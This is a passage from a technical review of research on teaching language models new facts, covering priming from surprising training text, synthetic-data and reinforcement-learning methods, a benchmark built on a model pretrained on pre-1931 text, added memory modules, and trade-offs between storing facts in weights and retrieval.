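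Dang and colleagues found that the wording of the questions matters as well as the names, and that the damage spreads mostly through shared wording rather than shared meaning. They trained a model on reasoning tasks about invented people, then tested it on known people. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the same task. On tasks with similar wording, it fell by 18.8% if the meaning was the same and by 16.6% if it was different. On tasks with different wording, it fell by only 6.7% and 5.9%, respectively.

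During this training, the model paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. Dang and colleagues largely reversed this by ending the training with known facts. When the last 20% of the examples were known facts, accuracy on known questions came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well, so the order of the training data matters by itself. The run was too short for the model to learn most of the unknown facts, so it doesn't show whether ending with known facts would erase new facts that the model had learned well.

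### New facts in the wrong places

A model can also use a new fact in answers that have nothing to do with it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. After a model learned a fanciful text that associates joy with the colour vermilion, it began to suggest vermilion as the colour of polluted water, sand and human skin.

They studied 1,320 short texts, which ranged from true facts to absurd stories and scrambled words. Each ended with or contained one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" or "ramen". They trained a model on one text at a time, placing it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data, and then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme. The priming score is the average, over these prompts, of

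P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt).

A score of 1 means no change. The score is a ratio, so a keyword can become 100 times as likely and still be rare, but primed keywords did appear more often in samples of the models' text.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword, in the context of the text containing it, before training on that text. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread to other prompts, while more probable ones caused little priming. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, so the pattern isn't just a difference between common and rare words. It held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce it. Placing the text in the prompt instead of training on it had a much weaker effect.

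Surprise is therefore a better explanation than unfamiliarity. "Vermilion" is a familiar word, but the sentence around it makes it improbable. A missing fact can be just as surprising as an absurd one. The name of an obscure company's founder probably starts far below 1 in 1,000, while the country where the company is based may well start above that. Names, dates and codes would be more likely to spread than answers from a short list if the threshold applies to ordinary facts.

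### Two ways to limit the spread

Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise causes priming by changing only the wording of a text. In their "stepping-stone" method, another model rewrites the text so that related words come first and make the keyword easier to predict. For example, where the original states that ripe bananas are vermilion, the new version first describes them as a bright red-orange. They applied this to the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

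Some of this fall might have come from choosing the most extreme cases, whose scores would tend to be lower on a second attempt. But two other kinds of rewriting reduced priming less in the same comparison, which supports the explanation based on surprise. The content stayed the same, so the way a fact is written affects how far it spreads.

The other remedy changes the weight update instead of the text. After training, Sun and colleagues undid the largest 8% of the weight changes and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, this reduced the median priming score by 96%, while the model's memory of the text stayed largely intact and its predictions of Wikipedia text did not get worse. Results in Gemma and Llama were similar. Undoing only 4% had little effect, and Sun, Miller and colleagues found that undoing the largest 20% erased an absurd claim, so the useful range may be narrow.

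Nobody has explained why this works. One idea is that a surprising text causes more priming because learning it requires a larger change in probability. Priming rose with memorisation during the first few training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. The tests of both remedies count a text as learned if the keyword is likely to follow the text's own words. This is an easy standard to meet, and it doesn't show whether the model can still answer questions about the fact.

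Training on many documents about one fact can also change how a model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through synthetic document finetuning. The researchers compared each model's internal states with the original model's on the first few words of random web pages, and the average difference indicated the training topic. When they amplified this difference in a model trained on false baking advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began describing a method for baking cakes.

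Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this bias, which suggests that the bias comes more from the documents being uniform than from the fact being new. But in some cases the mixture also made the model learn the intended fact less well.

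## Which methods put new facts into a model best, and when is the prompt better?

Putting the source text in the prompt is usually the most accurate way to give a model a new fact, if a retrieval system can find the right text. Among methods that change the model's weights, training on large amounts of varied text generated from the source works well, and reinforcement learning can then help the model recall and use those facts. Answering from the weights can be faster than retrieval and is occasionally more accurate, but new facts take longer to add or change.

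The fairest comparisons use facts that a model can't have learned in pretraining, such as news from after its cutoff. The studies that introduced two influential methods for generating training text used older sources, so their results mainly show how well a model learns obscure facts.

### Turning one source into many

Pretraining text states a well-known fact in many ways, while a new fact may appear in only one document. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to make up for this by generating text from 265 articles and short books totaling about 1.3 million tokens.

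Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps. First, a language model lists the important people, places and concepts in a document. Then it receives the document with two or three items from the list and writes about how they are related. A document with 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short text can produce a lot of varied training material. GPT-4 Turbo turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many.

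Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on this text, then tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the sources. Each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of percentage points to the model's accuracy. With all 455 million tokens, it gained 80% as much accuracy as it did from having the sources available when it answered. Training on repeated paraphrases of the sources worked less well, and the benefit of adding more soon shrank. Some of EntiGraph's gain may come from GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation of the books, since GPT-4 Turbo is a stronger model than Llama 3 8B.

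In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have the model propose strategies for studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a fact to related ones or asking itself questions. The model then applies each strategy to the document separately, and the results become its training text. In one version, the prompt also describes the upcoming test, and the model generates likely questions before it proposes strategies.

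They compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, generating about 4 billion words with each. One test had 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. The other used companies' financial filings.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Filings: finding information | Filings: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
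| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, with the test described | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| None, but documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, training a model with Active Reading worked as well as putting the documents in the same model's prompt. But that model was poor at answering from documents, whereas Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 90.6% of the questions correctly when given the same ones. The Wikipedia articles were also almost certainly in the pretraining text, so the facts were rare in that text rather than absent from it.

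The variety of the text probably matters more than the number of answers it contains. In a sample of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers covered the most correct answers, but the model learned less from them than from Active Reading's texts, which were more varied. The 8B model also learned slightly more from its own text (66.3%) than from a 70B model's text (62.3%).

When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the collection, the model recalled far fewer facts from the original ones. Raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text restored its recall, with the same number of training steps on the original articles. Lin and colleagues don't know why the ordinary text helped, but suggest it may reverse the decline in knowledge entropy that Kim and colleagues measured.

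They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, training on 8 trillion tokens. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. But 8 trillion tokens is more than half of the 15 trillion that Yang and colleagues say leading open models were pretrained on in 2024, so adding facts at that scale is more like pretraining a model again than editing it.

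### What reinforcement learning adds

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't teach a fact if the model never samples the right answer, as Tan and colleagues found with their hidden identifiers. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) solve this by adding the right answer during training. Their method, GRIN, starts with ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers that the model itself extracts from each sentence of the new documents. The model then reads whole documents and writes broader questions, each with a reference answer. In the last stage, the model answers each question eight times without the document, and GRIN adds the reference answer as a ninth attempt.

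Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 0.5 for following the required format. If all eight attempts are wrong, they all equal the average, so ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. With the reference answer included, the average is

(8 × 0.5 + 2) / 9 ≈ 0.67.

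The reference answer is now 1.33 points above the average, and each wrong answer is 0.17 below it. As the model improves, the gap between the reference answer and the average shrinks, reaching zero once all eight attempts are right. Training therefore starts much like fine-tuning and gradually becomes reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

Hou and colleagues mix in outside answers, as earlier methods did, but they removed the ratio that scaled each answer's effect. That ratio depends on the probability the model currently gives the answer. For an unknown fact, this probability is close to zero, so a model trained with the ratio learns almost nothing from the right answer.

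The GRIN tests used 776 documents that were new to Qwen3-4B. Some were Wikipedia pages created after the model's cutoff, and the others were older passages included because the model had failed the accompanying questions. The "inference" questions require a further step, such as working out how old someone was when they took a job.

| Method | Single facts | Several facts in one answer | Inference |
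|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Self-Tuning, the best fine-tuning method | 54.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| GRIN | 52.5% | 21.2% | 31.7% |
| Retrieval | 69.5% | 11.3% | 39.3% |
| Correct document in the prompt | 76.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% |

GRIN was no better than Self-Tuning at recalling single facts, but it scored more than four times as high on inference. Fine-tuning on GRIN's broader questions scored only 9.3% on inference, so the questions alone don't explain the gain. That comparison is somewhat biased against fine-tuning, because Hou and colleagues deliberately kept noisy questions that they expected to mislead it.

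Retrieval still had the higher average on these new facts, at 40.0% against 35.1% for GRIN. On a companion set of contradicted facts, GRIN led by 43.7% to 38.6%, mainly because retrieval did badly on questions that needed several facts. But after GRIN, the model went back to its old answer in at least one of five samples on 24% of the single-fact questions, compared with 9% for retrieval.

A model that is better at answering from a document would benefit more from having it in the prompt. With the correct document in the prompt, Qwen3-4B averaged only 49% on the new facts, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 94%. GRIN also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to generate eight answers to every question. Hou and colleagues expect that for the largest models the compute required may approach that of full retraining. They tested only one round of new facts.

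### Teaching later history to a model from 1930

*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, to measure how well current models can write training data about facts from after 1930. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) pretrained Talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

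Seven models each turned Wikipedia summaries into training examples with a passage, a question and an answer. Each model could submit up to 10,000 examples at a time, receive a score and revise them, for at most 20 rounds or 24 hours. Every round started from the original Talkie and used the same training method. A frozen copy of Talkie received the passage and the question, while the copy in training received only the question and learned to match the frozen copy's probabilities for the answer.

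The test has 1,000 facts, 100 for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. Half are about people and half about events. The option with the highest average log-probability per token counts as Talkie's answer, so the test doesn't depend on Talkie's ability to follow instructions. A second test, hidden from the seven models, measures whether Talkie keeps its knowledge of the period before 1931. The table shows five of the seven models.

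| Source of the training data | Later facts, average of three runs | Later facts, best run | Older facts, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.1% | – | 47.8% |
| Rules designed by people | 48.4% | – | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.4% | 57.3% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 56.6% | 47.6% |
| Claude 4.7 | 54.9% | 55.4% | 50.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Kimi-3 | 60.6% | 62.4% | 48.7% |

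The best data raised Talkie's score on later facts by more than 20 points, with little loss of older knowledge. In 14 of the 21 runs, Talkie did slightly better on older facts than before training. The worst run, which used data from GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered its score on older facts by 6 points to 41.9%. A multiple-choice test may miss some forgetting, though, because it tests only recognition.

The scores on later facts are a little too high because Yuan and colleagues used the same 1,000 questions to pick the best round of each run and to score it. Some of Talkie's remaining errors may also concern facts missing from the 10,000 examples. Yuan and colleagues report one score for all ten decades, so it's unclear whether facts from the 2020s were harder to teach than facts from the 1930s.

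Variety seems to have helped here too. In its best run, Kimi-3 replaced up to ten questions per source with five selected questions and their paraphrases, and Talkie's score rose from 58.9% to 61.5%.

This is an unusually clean test because the facts are real but almost none of them appear in the pretraining text. A model with a recent cutoff can be tested only on a short period of later events, many of them predictable. Invented facts are certain to be new, but they don't belong to a connected history.

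The separation isn't perfect. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because their filter missed some later text. They also used current Claude models to judge its answers and to hold practice conversations with it, which may have introduced more modern knowledge. Talkie's 39.1% score before training may therefore include some real knowledge as well as guesses.

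Talkie also differs from current models in ways that probably make new facts harder to learn. It trained on far less text, much of it with scanning errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie did worse than a modern model with the same architecture and training computation, even on questions that would have made sense in 1930. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version struggles with fill-in-the-blank questions, a task on which recent reasoning models score above 90%.

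Missing background may matter even more. A model that learns last month's news already has information about most of the countries, companies and technologies involved, while Talkie has to learn who founded a software company with hardly any information about what software is. By one broad measure, however, text from after its cutoff is about as unfamiliar to Talkie as such text is to a modern model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how many bits per byte models need to encode text from before and after their cutoffs. Talkie needed 1.41 times as many for the later text, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct needed 1.42 times as many.

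### A separate memory for the news

In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of new facts. They collected about 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025, after the cutoff of the Qwen3 models they tested, and translated them into English. The documents contain 342 million tokens, and GPT-5 wrote 10,000 test questions about them.

RING copies the feed-forward part of every layer. The original stays frozen, and the copy stores the news. In each layer, a small learned router sends each token to either the original or the copy.

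Training has three stages. In the first, the copy learns to predict the news text, sometimes with the later part of a passage visible while it predicts the beginning. In the second, the model learns to write out a relevant passage from memory before it answers. This stage trains the router and a gate that selects among the stored information, but leaves that information unchanged. The third uses reinforcement learning to reward the right passage and the right answer.

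The table gives the results for English questions. Retrieval with reranking fetches ten passages and uses a second model to pick the best three.

| Method | Accuracy, 8B model | Accuracy, 14B model | Seconds to first token, 8B | Seconds to first token, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.8% | 7.3% | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| LoRA | 21.4% | 22.7% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 26.9% | 28.8% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
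| RING | 35.1% | 41.2% | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Retrieval, one passage | 33.8% | 31.8% | 1.81 | 2.60 |
| Retrieval with reranking | 39.5% | 38.3% | 4.05 | 4.85 |

RING clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, but it beat retrieval with reranking only for the 14B model in English. In Chinese, retrieval with reranking scored higher, 41.1% to 32.4% with the 8B model and 39.8% to 37.9% with the 14B model. Even the best scores are low, which suggests that the systems often missed the right article or misread it.

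RING's speed advantage is also smaller than it looks in the table. Its first token is the start of a passage of about 200 tokens that it writes before answering, while a model given retrieved text can start answering immediately. Time to a complete answer would be a fairer measure.

Removing reinforcement learning lowered RING's accuracy with the 8B model from 35.1% to 28.4%. Reinforcement learning trains the search rather than the memory, so the model must have stored some facts that it couldn't yet recall. RING's accuracy also stayed above 30% as Xu and colleagues added up to 100,000 documents in sequence, while accuracy after full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to 12%.

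### Does an added memory count as editing?

RING leaves the original weights unchanged, so it doesn't edit the original model in the strict sense. A developer could get the old model back by removing the memory and the router. But RING stores the news in weights rather than in text that the model reads when it answers, so the enlarged model has learned facts that the original had not. LoRA also starts as an addition, but a developer can merge its matrices into the original weights. RING's additions can't be merged this way because its router chooses between two feed-forward parts.

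*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes a system that keeps the base model frozen and adds new facts as entries in an outside memory, where they take effect immediately without training. This is closer to updating a database than to editing a model.

The difference matters most for contradicted facts. If the old answer is still in the frozen weights, the model can give it again whenever the router makes the wrong choice. With a missing fact, the model may have no firm old answer to fall back on, so an added memory provides most of the benefit of an edit.

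### Fetching the text when the model answers

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* compares training and retrieval on more than 10,000 multi-hop questions about events in 2024, after the cutoffs of the three models tested. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Before | Trained on documents | Retrieval | Trained on questions |
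|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The test is biased towards training on questions, the method that appears to work best by a clear margin. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same short pieces of text, so many of them probably cover the same facts. The models trained on questions also had an added classifier that learned to pick an option, and it may have learned to recognise features of generated wrong answers. Training a model on questions about other events would show how much of the score comes from those features.

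The test probably understates how well training on documents can work. It applied LoRA only to parts of the attention layers, and both Kaplan and colleagues and Tan and colleagues found that models store few new facts there. Training the feed-forward layers on more varied text might have narrowed the gap with retrieval.

How well retrieval works depends heavily on how the texts are stored. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) compares retrieval with a method that writes facts into cells inside a model without changing the released file. The unedited model missed 84% of the questions. When every entry in the search index was a single clean sentence, a simple keyword search found the answer for 98% of questions, and the model answered 97% correctly. Retrieval missed the answer more often when the index held longer chunks of text or when a question needed several facts. With the facts in their weights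 and no retrieval, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 82% correctly and a 4-billion-parameter model answered 90%.

### Models designed to look facts up

Another approach is to pretrain a model so that it doesn't have to memorise specific facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) call such a model an LMLM in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They used a language model to mark facts in 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and stored them in a database of 54.6 million triples. In the training text, each marked fact follows a database query, such as one for Napoleon's date of birth. The training loss excludes the returned value, so the model learns to write the query and use the result but gets no direct training to produce the value from memory.

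When the trained model writes a query, the system finds the closest entry in the database and inserts that entry's value into the text. A 382-million-parameter model of this kind wrote biographies that scored 31.9% on a measure of the share of claims that are supported, with a penalty for short answers. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%, and Llama 2 7B scored 34.0%.

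An LMLM isn't always better than ordinary retrieval. With 355-million-parameter GPT-2 models, the LMLM scored higher on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%), but retrieval scored higher on completing factual statements (75.8% against 58.7%). Retrieval was probably at a disadvantage, because it seems to have used OpenAI's original GPT-2, whose scores are listed as the starting point, rather than a model trained on the same Wikipedia text as the LMLM.

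An LMLM can gain or forget a fact through a change to its database, without any training. But the model has to go through this kind of pretraining first, so the method doesn't help someone who wants to update an existing model. The database also holds only short facts, and Zhao and colleagues consider retrieval better suited to long explanations and multi-hop questions. *KARLA* (2026) describes a newer method in which a model also draws facts from a database as it writes.

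### When are the weights worth the cost?

The case for retrieval is strongest when facts change often or users need to check the source. A developer can add or remove a document without training the model, which avoids the risk of it forgetting something else. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. RING has both problems because it needs more training for every update and may distort the passage it writes from memory. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest checking against external documents where exact citations matter.

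Retrieval can fail even when the right document exists. The search may miss it, or the model may not search when it needs to. A model that has the document may still ignore it or, as *KARLA* notes, mix it with what it learned in pretraining.

Storing facts in the weights makes more sense for a stable body of knowledge that many people ask about, especially if answers have to be fast. The model then needs no search index and reads a shorter prompt. Lin and colleagues also argue that knowledge in the weights may help with indirect questions, where it isn't obvious what to search for. The evidence for this is mixed. GRIN beat retrieval on questions that needed several new facts, but many other trained models fail to combine facts they can recall.

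By a rough estimate, training a model on new facts takes less computation than adding retrieved text to its prompts only after millions of questions. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one, so training once on the 455 million tokens that Yang and colleagues generated is equivalent to reading about 1.4 billion. In *In-Cell Learning*, prompts had 75 tokens without retrieved text and 90 to 827 with it, a difference of 15 to 752 tokens per question. At 752 extra tokens per question, the two methods use equal computation after about 1.8 million questions, and at 15 after about 91 million. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to generate the training text and run the search.

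Weights and retrieval also work well together. Yang and colleagues found that retrieval gave better answers with the model they trained on EntiGraph text than with the original model. *In-Cell Learning* reports that combining the two raised accuracy from 82–90% with the weights alone to 98–99%.
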